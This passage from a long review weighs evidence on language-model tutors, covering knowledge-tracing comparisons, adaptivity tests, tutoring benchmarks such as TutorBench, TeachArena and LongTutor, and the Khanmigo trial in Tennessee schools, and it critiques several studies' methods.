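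The figures for GPT-4o mini and Gemini are more realistic because they come from the companies' own online services. GPT-4o mini cost over 1,300 times as much as SemKT, but only about 2 cents per pupil per year. The cost would matter more if a tutor needed a new estimate for every skill after every answer. DKT calculates all of these at once, but a language model prompted in this way has to make a separate prediction for each one.

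Eedi built the winning model, so it has an interest in this result. It also chose small language models for the comparison. Llama has 1 billion parameters and Qwen has 7 billion, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have 8 billion and 4 billion by the study's estimates. The comparison is good evidence against using a cheap general model for this job, but it didn't include any of the large models available at the time.

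SemKT, which used the text of the questions, was only 0.1 points more accurate than SAKT, which did not. The test used the same questions as the training data, which had about 120 answers per question, so SAKT could probably learn how hard each question was without the text. The text should be more useful for a question that no pupil has answered before.

In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the full text of Eedi questions and the answers of almost 40,000 pupils. They report that their method beat DKT and other neural networks, and did much better on new pupils and new questions, though they held back only ten questions to test performance on new ones.

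This conflicts somewhat with Eedi's own study, in which a fine-tuned Llama model performed slightly worse than DKT. Norris and colleagues used data from about three times as many pupils, which may explain the difference. Both studies suggest that a small language model can roughly match knowledge tracing after training on enough pupils' answers.

### When there are few pupils to learn from

A new tutoring program has no past answers on which to train DKT. In *CLST*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues addressed this problem by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an open language model, on the answers of 8 to 64 pupils. The prompt named the skill each question tested, such as "division", but did not include the question itself. The table shows AUC on new pupils.

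| Data | Mistral, no fine-tuning | CLST, 64 pupils | DKT, 64 pupils | Best other model, 64 pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009, maths | 0.675 | 0.711 | 0.654 | 0.684 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.645 | 0.722 | 0.684 | 0.695 |
| Eedi, maths | 0.601 | 0.661 | 0.595 | 0.646 |
| Science | 0.557 | 0.604 | 0.544 | 0.572 |
| Social studies | 0.552 | 0.596 | 0.549 | 0.581 |

CLST did best on all five datasets. Even without fine-tuning, Mistral beat DKT on four of them. With only 8 pupils to learn from, CLST still matched or beat every other model. On the Eedi data, it tied with a simple version of BKT that treated all of maths as one skill.

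The skill names gave the model useful information. When Jung and colleagues replaced them with numbers, AUC fell from 0.722 to 0.659 on the algebra data, but only from 0.661 to 0.658 on the Eedi data. Fine-tuning also improved calibration, which was initially poor.

These scores are still low. An AUC of about 0.6 in science and social studies is not much better than guessing. On the ASSISTments data, DKT usually does better than CLST's 0.711 when trained on data from thousands of pupils. A developer might therefore start with a method like CLST and switch to a conventional model once enough pupils have used the program.

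### Summaries of a pupil's knowledge in prose

Knowledge tracing produces a number for each skill, which cannot show that a pupil forgets to carry when adding. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, had a language model write a short description of what a pupil knows. A second language model then predicted the pupil's next answers from this description alone. A teacher can read and correct the description, and developers can test it by checking the predictions, which should be worse if the description misses something important.

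Berthon and van der Schaar compared this method with 14 trained models and with language models that read the pupil's record directly. One of their tests used 623 Eedi pupils who had each answered at least 40 questions in one sitting.

| Method, Eedi data | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AKT, the best knowledge tracing model | 72% | 0.66 |
| DKT | 66% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, reading the record | 67% | 0.76 |
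| GPT-5, reading the record | 71% | not available |
| GPT-5, writing and using a description | 68% | not available |
| GPT-5's description with a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 0.73 |

Gemma 3 27B was not trained on pupils' answers, yet it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than every trained model in this test. This is probably the strongest evidence that a language model can predict pupils' answers when it can read the questions. However, the knowledge tracing models were trained on data from only a few hundred pupils, compared with 12,800 in Eedi's own study. On data from a Chinese maths platform, Gemma's AUC was 0.78, slightly below the best trained model's 0.81.

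Gemma's accuracy on the Chinese data was only 33%, because pupils got 85% of the questions right and Gemma predicted far too many mistakes. Its high AUC means a different cut-off would correct most of this error. Tests that record only yes-or-no predictions, such as Worden and colleagues', may miss a model's ability to rank questions by how likely pupils are to get them right.

Berthon and van der Schaar also created simulated pupils, each with particular skills and misconceptions. GPT-4o correctly predicted 98% of the pupils' answers when it was given accurate descriptions of the pupils, but only 80% when it had to write the descriptions itself from their earlier answers. In one example, three models identified the skills the pupil had mastered, but only o1 identified any of the pupil's misconceptions.

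Information from a teacher can improve the predictions. In another test, the researchers removed all the questions on one skill from a simulated pupil's record, then added one sentence to the description to indicate whether the pupil had mastered that skill. Accuracy rose from 75% to 79%.

Simulated pupils are easier to describe than real ones because they apply their misconceptions consistently. The method also assumes that a pupil's knowledge doesn't change during the session, so it is closer to a short diagnostic test than to tracking learning over a term.

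### Giving the model other pupils' records

A language model usually sees only one pupil's record, while a knowledge tracing model has learned from many. Some researchers have tried to make up for this by adding other pupils' records to the prompt. *CaRe-KT* (Mohammadi, Berahmand and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent methods that find similar pupils and give those pupils' answers to a language model.

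In *MERIT*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted past pupils into groups and had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain why typical pupils in each group had got a particular question right or wrong. To predict whether a pupil will get the next question right, their program finds the three most relevant of these examples and gives them to another language model along with the pupil's record. The prompt also labels the next question easy, medium or hard, and tells the model not to predict success on a hard question just because the pupil has got several easy ones right.

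With Gemini 2.5 Flash making the predictions, MERIT reached an AUC of 0.824 on the 2009 ASSISTments data, compared with 0.749 for DKT. Its AUC fell to 0.671 without the examples and to 0.702 without the warning. Adding other pupils' raw records without the explanations brought no improvement.

These results are promising, but Li and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the difficulty ratings. If the ratings were based partly on the answers that the model had to predict, they would help reveal those answers. In the paper's main example, a pupil correctly answers five questions rated exactly 0 for difficulty, then fails one rated exactly 1.

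MERIT's results table also covers two earlier methods. Explainable few-shot knowledge tracing, published in 2025 by a different group led by Haoxuan Li, uses a language model to judge a pupil from a short record. Its AUC on the 2009 data was only 0.611. In January 2026, Unggi Lee and colleagues proposed using a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, with no training on pupils' answers. Their method appears in the table under another name, apparently with an AUC of 0.813 on the 2009 data. It did worse than DKT on the other two maths datasets, with 0.696 against 0.751 on ASSISTments data from 2012 and 0.678 against 0.729 on Eedi data. These scores come from the developers of a competing method, so they may not show either method at its best.

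### Why solving problems is a different skill

A model can solve the spice problem from the question alone, by dividing 9 by 3/4. To predict that a pupil will write 27, it also has to know that this pupil tends to ignore denominators, and judge whether the pupil will do so this time. The question contains very little information about either.

Language models may also have seen too few mistakes in training. Worden and colleagues suggest that the training text consists mostly of correct reasoning, which would explain why Llama 3.3 almost always expected pupils to succeed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models were worse at recognising reasoning based on a misconception than correct reasoning.

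Another advantage of knowledge tracing models is that they can predict pupils' wrong answers without identifying the cause. If 80% of pupils get an easy calculation wrong because the diagram beside it is confusing, DKT can learn from their answers that the question is hard. A language model that reads the question may rate it as easy because the calculation is easy, and getting better at maths would not change that.

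However, skill at solving problems does help once the model knows what the pupil misunderstands. GPT-4o scored 98% when given accurate descriptions of the misconceptions, which shows that it could work out what a pupil with a given misconception would answer. Identifying the misconception from the pupil's earlier answers was harder, and current models also struggled with this in the diagnosis tests described above.

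Pupils slip and guess, which also limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. If a pupil has a 70% chance of getting each question right, no model can predict more than about 70% of the answers correctly on average. This may partly explain why even the best model in Eedi's study was right only 72.8% of the time.

### Which models the evidence covers

The newest leading commercial model in these studies is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, with reasoning set to the minimum. The other models include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open-weight models such as Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to their performance.

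It isn't clear how much better a stronger model would be at this task. When reading the Eedi records directly, GPT-5 predicted 71% of answers correctly and GPT-4o 66%. But in Li, Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of exam questions, GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at estimating what people find difficult. Extra reasoning had mixed effects in Worden and colleagues' tests. The Thinking version of Qwen3 was slightly better than the Instruct version at predicting whether a pupil would be right (AUC 0.555 against 0.539), but worse at picking the most common wrong option (40% against 48%).

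A developer with past answers on file can test a newer model fairly cheaply. The model should estimate the probability that each answer it has not seen is correct, and the developer should compare these estimates with those of a small knowledge tracing model and with each question's average success rate. Without the comparison with average success rates, a model that only predicts which questions are hard may appear to predict how individual pupils will do.

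## Choosing the next hint, question or explanation

A tutor's estimates affect a pupil only through what the tutor does next. If an estimate is too high, the tutor may move the pupil on too early or hold back a hint the pupil needs. If it is too low, the pupil has to practise a skill they already have.

In Hooshyar and colleagues' test, the language model without fine-tuning predicted 20% of the wrong answers and DKT predicted 64%. If 12 pupils in a class of 30 were going to get the next question wrong, and the tutor offered help in advance to every pupil it expected to fail, the language model would find about 2 of the 12 and DKT about 8. Both would also offer help to some of the 18 pupils who were going to answer correctly.

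| | Would fail, gets help | Would fail, gets no help | Would succeed, gets help anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (finds 20%) | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| DKT (finds 64%) | 8 | 4 | 3 |

A developer can make either system find more of the 12 by lowering the predicted risk of failure at which it offers help, but more pupils will then get help they don't need. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If leaving a struggling pupil without a hint is three times as bad as giving an unnecessary one, the tutor should offer the hint whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. An unnecessary ten-minute explanation wastes more of a pupil's time than a hint does, so its threshold should be higher. This rule only works if the probabilities are well calibrated.

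One wrong decision can also lead to others. If the tutor moves a pupil on before they can divide constants, the pupil will get longer equations wrong, and the tutor may then attribute the errors to the new topic.

### What counts as adapting

Even a perfect estimate helps only if the tutor acts on it. Adaptivity is how far a tutor's next move depends, in a useful way, on what the pupil has done. Choosing hints at random would vary them without helping anyone. A tutor that always replied "check your working" would often give sensible advice, but it would not be adapting to the pupil.

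Researchers test whether a model's replies depend on the pupil by changing what the model is told about the pupil and comparing the replies. They judge the quality of the replies by scoring them against a list of criteria or by checking whether the pupil does better afterwards. The pupil in such tests is usually another language model.

Few studies examine both how a tutor estimates a pupil's state and what happens when it acts on that estimate. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of LLM tutoring. Only 20 of the systems had an explicit estimate of the pupil's state, and 14 of those used it to choose a later action. Nine studies combined such an estimate, an action based on it, a stated teaching policy and some measure of what happened next. Adak and colleagues point out that many of the other studies never set out to cover more than one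 of these parts, but schools still have very little evidence that a tutor's estimate of a pupil's state leads to better teaching.

### Removing information about the pupil

Borchers and Shou tested whether models' replies depend on the records of Lynnette, the equation tutor. They used 75 extracts of 30 seconds each from sessions in which ten parents helped their children with equations. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o each suggested messages the parent could send.

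Each model first replied to the full record of a situation. It then replied to five shortened versions, each with one of these items removed:

- the pupil's correct steps
- the pupil's incorrect steps
- the next step that Lynnette recommended
- the knowledge components involved
- any hints that Lynnette had displayed

This produced 75 × 6 × 3 = 1,350 replies. The researchers compared them using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of 3,072 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists measures how much the two replies differ in meaning.

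Language models often word their replies differently even when the prompt stays the same, so some distance between replies is normal. Borchers and Shou used a randomisation test to allow for this. For each item, they calculated the average distance between the 75 full-record replies and the 75 matching replies without that item. They then pooled all 150 replies, paired them at random and recalculated the average distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If the original average was larger than at least 95% of the random averages, they concluded that the item had affected the model's replies.

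Only one of the 15 tests found a significant change in a model's replies, when Llama 3 70B was not shown the pupil's incorrect steps (p = .035). Borchers and Shou conclude that even the best model barely approached the adaptivity of an intelligent tutoring system, and that LLM tutors are therefore unlikely to help pupils learn as much as the older systems do.

The test was much too strict to support that conclusion. Each original pair consisted of two replies about the same equation, but most of the random pairs consisted of replies about different situations. Two replies about the same equation will usually be alike, even if one of the prompts is missing an item. To pass the test, the change caused by removing an item had to outweigh this similarity. In 12 of the 15 tests, the original pairs were closer together than the random pairs typically were. A fairer test would have compared the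 original distances with those between two replies to the same complete prompt.

A null result could also mean that the removed information was still available elsewhere in the prompt. In the example record from earlier, the knowledge component, the recommended next step and the parent's message all point to dividing the constant. A model that loses any one of these can get the same information from the other two, so its reply need not change. In some situations Lynnette had not displayed a hint, so removing the hint item took nothing out of the prompt.

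The strict test makes the one positive result more convincing, although with 15 tests it could still be luck. The item involved is also the most sensible one for a tutor to respond to, since a pupil's errors are usually the best guide to what to say next.

Borchers and Shou also used a program trained on human tutors' answers to rate the replies. It gave higher ratings to replies that praised effort and corrected mistakes indirectly. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, scored highest, with 68% of its responses to errors rated sound, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama 3 70B. But it produced the three suggestions requested in the prompt only 35% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Many of its replies, such as asking the pupil to explain what to do next, were also so general that they would fit almost any equation. A reply can therefore earn a high rating for teaching style without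 adapting to the pupil.

All three models date from 2024, and the researchers did not run the same test on Lynnette's own hints. The study is more useful as an early attempt to measure adaptivity than as a judgment of current tutors.

### Giving the tutor a wrong diagnosis

A more direct test is to replace a piece of information with a false one. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gave tutors the wrong diagnosis of a pupil's mistake. Doing this to real children would be hard to justify, so the pupils were simulated. GPT-5-mini played a pupil with a particular misconception, talked with the tutor for five turns and then tried a new problem that tested the same idea.

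The tutors were five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each taught the pupil in 106 scenarios under several conditions. In the condition with a wrong diagnosis, the tutor received a different misconception of the same broad type, for example one procedural error in place of another. Here are the shares of pupils who solved the new problem, as judged by GPT-5-mini:

| What the tutor received | Pupils who succeeded |
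|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 78.5% |
| Correct diagnosis | 76.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 80.8% |

Two other judging models also gave slightly higher scores to the tutors with the wrong diagnosis, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues then put the diagnosis at the start of the prompt and told the tutor to address it directly. The results were again almost equal, at 81.7% with the correct diagnosis and 82.1% with the wrong one.

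That average includes one model with a large difference. With the emphasised prompt, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded with 89% of pupils when the diagnosis was correct and 75% when it was wrong, while the other four models did slightly better with the wrong diagnosis. A gap of 14 percentage points over 106 scenarios is hard to attribute to chance, so Llama probably did follow the diagnosis, even when it was wrong.

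For the others, the most obvious explanation is that they did not use the diagnosis. But they could also see the problem and the pupil's answer, so they may have worked out the mistake themselves, in which case ignoring a false label would be a strength. A correct diagnosis may also have helped too little to detect, since the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 points.

Another possibility is that the simulated pupil would have recovered regardless of what the tutor did. GPT-5-mini solved 98% of the new problems when it was not playing a role, 7% when it played a pupil with a misconception and had no tutoring, and 81% after tutoring. It kept to the role until the tutoring began, but it could already solve almost every problem. A real pupil with a misconception may have to learn something new, and general encouragement to think again is much less likely to be enough.

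Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not distinguish between these explanations. They did not repeat the wrong-diagnosis test with larger models, which may follow a diagnosis more closely. Doing so would help only if the diagnosis were usually right, and current models' diagnoses are often wrong.

### One set of conversations, two success rates

In the same study, a tutor's success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues scored 2,250 conversations in three ways. An exact-match program, like those in many maths benchmarks, found the expected answer in the pupil's final response in 42.1% of cases. A program that extracted numbers and allowed a small tolerance accepted 45.8%. GPT-5-mini, which also gave credit for other wording and for sound reasoning, accepted 81.3%.

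GPT-5-mini accepted 949 responses that the exact-match program had rejected. Of these, 222 had the right number in an unexpected form. The other 727 also failed the numerical check, so most of the disagreement comes from a decision to reward signs of understanding even without the expected answer.

People mostly agreed with GPT-5-mini. In a sample of 100 coherent conversations, the majority vote of three people counted 88% of pupils as successful, compared with 89% for GPT-5-mini and 52% for exact matching. However, they were told to judge understanding instead of checking the number, which made them likely to agree with the more generous method. They also agreed only moderately with each other (average kappa 0.51).

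When GPT-5-mini judged the five tutors, their success rates ranged only from 78% to 84%, so the scoring method mattered far more than the choice of tutor. A school comparing success rates from two companies should therefore ask how each defined success. If the question is only whether a pupil can now do the problem alone, the stricter numbers deserve more attention than Lee and colleagues give them, provided that the program recognises equivalent forms of an answer.

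### Scoring the quality of replies

Most benchmarks judge the tutor's reply without involving a pupil. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, contains 1,490 examples in science, maths and computing. In each one, a model has to adapt an explanation to a confused student, comment on a student's work or give a hint. Expert tutors wrote a separate checklist for every example, and Claude Sonnet 4 marks the replies against it. A reply typically gains 5 points for meeting an important criterion and 1 for a minor one, and loses 5 for a serious failure such as giving away the answer when the student wanted a hint.

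The best score in 2025 was 55.7%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. By late November 2026, Muse Spark led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* page with 68.6%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The leaderboard does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Apart from Muse Spark, newer models have hardly improved on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0%, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 scored 53.5%, below GPT-5's 55.3%. These newer models are generally much better at solving problems, so the score must depend largely on something other than problem-solving ability. It may also depend on the particular preferences of the expert tutors and the marking model, which would limit how far better teaching could raise it.

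Scale AI's benchmark excludes easier cases, because it kept an example only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. A score of 56% therefore does not mean that a model fails nearly half of ordinary tutoring tasks. The differences between skills are more useful to a developer. The 16 models in the 2025 evaluation averaged 53% on recognising correct and incorrect steps, but only 37% on offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies.

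Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, found a similar gap in maths up to grade 8. Their benchmark, KMP-Bench, covers whole teaching conversations and individual tutoring skills. Models did well on tasks with a checkable solution, such as solving a problem, but did much worse at applying teaching principles and writing valid new problems.

Weakness at writing problems is a particular concern when an LLM tutor makes up its own practice questions. If a question is impossible or has two right answers, the pupil's answer is poor evidence of what they know, and the tutor may lower its estimate of their knowledge because of its own mistake. Developers can catch some of these questions by having another program solve them before the pupil sees them. It is harder to check how well a tutor applies a teaching principle, because whether to give another hint or let the pupil struggle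 depends on the pupil.

### Adapting through a whole conversation

A hint that helps at the start of a conversation may be useless after three failed attempts. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge what a teacher should do with how well they do it. The researchers work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and on Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops language models. Their benchmark, TeachArena, has 354 tasks in three parts.

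The first part tests teaching decisions based on evidence about pupils. In one task, four learners score 3 out of 10 on the same algebra exercise. Leo has failed the same problem five times and changes nothing after opening a hint, while Tom is working above his usual level, corrects his own mistakes and has improved from 0 to 3. Leo needs guided help and Tom should carry on with problems of the same difficulty, but a tutor could not tell this from their scores alone.

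In the second part, the model teaches a simulated learner over several turns. The third part involves an instructor's request in a simulated course-management system, for instance to find the topics a class did badly on, revise the slides and write a quiz. These are the scores of some of the 17 models, where 1 is the maximum:

| Model | Teaching decisions | Tutoring | Course management |
|---|---|---|---|
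| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the lower scores in the second and third parts as a gap between knowing how to teach and teaching. But the three parts have different tasks and marking schemes, so a fall from 0.93 to 0.77 may only mean that the lower score was marked more harshly. The rankings are better evidence of a gap. A model's rank in teaching decisions was only weakly related to its rank in tutoring (a correlation of 0.24). GPT-5.5 came second from last in tutoring, while the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. However, all but one of the models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 in tutoring, so small differences could easily change their order.

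The 17 models tutored six kinds of simulated learner, including an anxious one and one with little motivation. For 15 of the models, the hardest to teach was a learner who is friendly and engaged but looks for shortcuts and asks the tutor to confirm answers. Models averaged 0.70 with this learner and 0.76 with the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants designed to resolve requests quickly have difficulty withholding answers. Many real pupils who use a chatbot for homework presumably behave much like this learner.

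Tutors can also give away too much in less obvious ways. In one conversation, a statistics student believes that a positive medical test means a 99% chance of having the disease. With the tutor's help, she works out that the chance is only one in six. The tutor then explains that most positive results must therefore be false, a conclusion she could have reached herself. The explanation is correct, but the tutor missed a chance to find out whether she understands her answer.

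Qwen3-Max, an earlier model from the same team, simulated the learners. This apparently did not favour Qwen3-Max as a tutor, since it came last in that part. A more serious limitation is that the scores do not measure whether real pupils would learn.

### Using months of history

*LongTutor* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with a longer record. It used real maths answers from Chinese primary school pupils. Each model received a pupil's last 100 questions, with the topics, dates and results, and a question the pupil had just got wrong. The model then had to answer factual questions about the record, diagnose the mistake and write a reply.

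In one example, a pupil works out that cutting a log into five pieces takes four cuts. Eleven days later, the same pupil miscounts the flights of stairs from the first floor to the fifth. Li and colleagues call this a transfer deficit, because the pupil has not recognised the same idea in a new setting. The best reply would remind the pupil of the log. The other possible diagnoses are forgetting, a gap in understanding and an error in carrying out a method, and each has its own recommended teaching strategy.

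| Model | Facts about the record | Diagnosis (F1) | Use of history in reply | Reply overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 40 | 2.8 out of 5 | 4.2 out of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 25 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 32 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33% | 15 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The F1 score gives each of the four diagnoses equal weight and has a maximum of 100. About half of the mistakes were errors in carrying out a method. A program that always gave that diagnosis would have an F1 score of about 17, but it would be right more often than any of the models, whose accuracy was below 50%. The task was difficult for the models because the records did not show what the pupil had written. Yet two education experts, working independently, agreed on the diagnoses with a kappa of 0.90, so the records apparently contained enough information for them.

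Most replies made little use of the pupil's history. For example, GPT-5 could usually find a particular question in the record, but scored only 1.4 out of 5 for using the record in its reply. Models were also poor at combining information from several dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 97% of questions about a single entry, but only 63% of questions that required combining several entries, such as counting the questions on a topic in one day.

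Diagnosis seemed to matter much more in LongTutor than in MisconceptDialogue, but the two studies measured different things. In LongTutor, replies scored 4.6 when the model received the correct diagnosis and 3.9 when it relied on a model's prediction. A judging model gives higher scores to replies that follow the strategy recommended for the correct diagnosis, so a reply based on another diagnosis will usually lose points. MisconceptDialogue measured whether the simulated pupil could solve a new problem. The pupil could well recover even if a wrong diagnosis led to a reply that experts would reject.

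Li and colleagues checked their scores for five tutors against the results of short conversations with a simulated pupil. The pupil solved the problem within three turns in 52% of sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% with the weakest tutor. Tutors with higher scores generally had more success, though GPT-5 did better with the pupil than expected from its score.

LongTutor includes a long record but only one decision, while EduClaw-Bench has AI agents tutor a simulated learner repeatedly over 30 days. According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models for Teaching and Learning*, the learners are based on real knowledge tracing data, and almost no combination of model and agent software kept up strong tutoring throughout. The models included GPT-5.5. The test requires tutors to remember the learner's progress, space out practice and keep to a plan, abilities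 that a single reply cannot show.

The result is plausible, but simulated learners become less trustworthy over longer periods. If a simulated learner forgets slightly too quickly, the error may hardly matter in a ten-minute conversation, but over 30 days it could make a sensible review schedule look bad. Adak and colleagues warn that such errors accumulate across sessions.

### Faults that developers can reduce

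A better prompt reduces some of these faults. In LongTutor, Li and colleagues varied the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured the effect of each change separately.

| Change to the prompt | Diagnosis (F1) | Reply, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 3.9 |
| Only the last 20 answers | 27.0 | 4.0 |
| Only answers on the same topics | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| Only the 20 most similar past answers | 21.4 | 3.3 |
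| Full record plus summary statistics | 49.2 | 3.9 |
| Full record plus teaching instructions | 28.7 | 4.6 |

Adding summary statistics improved diagnosis far more than any other change, which fits the models' trouble with counting across dates. An ordinary program can calculate these statistics almost instantly and without mistakes, so developers have little reason to leave that work to the language model.

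Detailed teaching instructions improved the replies most. Part of this gain may have come from telling the model what the judge would reward, but an instruction to connect a mistake with earlier work takes almost no effort to add.

Summary statistics greatly improved the model's diagnoses, raising the F1 score by 21 points, but the score for its replies stayed at 3.9. The model may have needed an explicit instruction to act on the diagnosis. Li and colleagues did not test summary statistics and teaching instructions together, the combination a developer would most want to know about.

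Memory can also make tutoring worse if it retrieves the wrong records. Many LLM systems retrieve the past entries most similar to the current question, but in LongTutor this led to worse diagnoses and replies than using the full record. A search for similar questions can miss a long gap in practice or a recent run of mistakes. Selecting all the answers on the same topics worked better, presumably because it kept the sequence intact.

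Other faults have been harder to fix. Telling the tutors in MisconceptDialogue to address the diagnosis directly had no clear effect overall. Tutors can also gradually stop following an instruction. Adak and colleagues describe a test of Spanish tutors that were told to keep to a learner's level but drifted from it as the conversation went on. A developer who checks only the first few replies would miss this change.

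Developers can also train a model to give away fewer answers, but the result depends on what the training rewards. In one experiment that Adak and colleagues describe, rewarding a tutor when simulated students solved the problem immediately made it reveal more solutions. Giving more weight to good teaching reduced this, but fewer students finished the problem in the short term. That trade-off may be reasonable, since a pupil who is still working on a problem may learn more than one who has copied the answer.

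Training on tutoring conversations has had mixed results. *From Solver to Tutor* reports that it improved models' scores on KMP-Bench, but the same researchers created both the training data and the benchmark. In LongTutor, a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained for education scored lower for its replies than the ordinary version (1.8 compared with 2.2) and was worse at finding facts in the record. Adak and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on student-tutor conversations made models less accurate and worse at reasoning. A developer who trains a model to teach should therefore check that it can still solve the problems it sets.

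## What pupils learn from language model tutors

Simulated pupils can't show how much real ones would learn, so the best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign pupils or classes to use an LLM tutor. Researchers usually give the results in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would typically move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The size of a gain means little unless we know what the comparison group did and whether pupils could use the AI during the test.

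Good trials are recent and still few. The November 2026 evidence review by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education includes 52 papers that measure the causal effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies of tools for students took place in US schools, where the March review had found none. The review warns against generalising from these five to US schools as a whole. It covers papers published up to June 2026, so it leaves out two large American trials that appeared in August.

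### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The longer of the two August trials tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the online learning non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions in a chat window beside the exercises. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. They believe their trial is the largest and longest of an AI tutor in public schools so far.

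All the pupils were in remedial maths, which the district schedules daily in blocks of 25 to 40 minutes for groups of roughly four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the 18 schools, those lessons included other maths software without an AI tutor, so the trial did not compare Khanmigo with having no technology.

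The researchers measured progress with MAP, a standardised test that the district gives every term. The analysis rightly included pupils who had left remedial maths, because pupils leave when their scores improve, and dropping them would have removed many of the programme's successes. The averages therefore include pupils who no longer had sessions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
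| Gain from being in a Khanmigo grade | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Average share of terms spent in remedial maths | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied gain for a full year of participation | 0.02 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Khan Academy practice per pupil | 5.7 hours | 10.8 hours | not reported |

The gain was close to zero in the first year and statistically significant in the second, but the difference between the years could be due to chance. The combined gain of 0.06 SD just missed the usual threshold for significance, although a separate analysis of progress within each term, which had more data, reached it.

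Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers the figure of 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he stresses that his organisation did not design or run the study. The 0.14 comes from dividing the second-year gain by the share of time that pupils actually spent in the programme. This assumes that pupils stop benefiting once they leave remedial maths. If they keep some of what they learned, the true gain from participating is smaller, so 0.14 is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

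Even the smaller estimated gains are useful for a programme that costs about $15 per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD, according to Oreopoulos and Low, but costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

It is less clear that the AI contributed to the gains. Each hour of practice in the trial raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor estimated gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used practice time most efficiently. The gains in the trial are therefore close to what a well-run practice programme would have produced without Khanmigo.

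Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that access to Khanmigo did not improve performance beyond Khan Academy practice alone. This slightly overstates the evidence. No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and the earlier estimates came from natural differences between classrooms, so a small benefit from the tutor could have gone unnoticed.

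### How pupils used Khanmigo

Khanmigo probably added little because pupils rarely talked to it. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages from the second year to about 100,000 exercise sessions. Of these pupils, 96% tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days. Even in sessions that included a mistake, the median pupil asked for help or replied to the tutor only 17% of the time.

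Most messages gave the tutor little to work with:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 15% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or asking for the answer | 13% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke or an essay about pizza | 9% |

A tutor that asks "what is 6 × 8?" should expect the reply "48", so a bare answer need not mean that the pupil is lazy. However, bare answers are weak evidence of how a pupil is thinking. A tutor that receives mostly numbers and clicks has little more evidence of this than a knowledge tracing program does.

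In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach by having the chat open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. After the trial ended, Khan Academy redesigned the tutor to take part in practice automatically.

Oreopoulos and Low also found that pupils who mastered more skills each week improved more. Pupils who chatted more did not improve more once the analysis accounted for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against the tutor than it seems, because holding skills constant would hide any benefit that came from chatting helping pupils to master skills.

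### Low use in other studies

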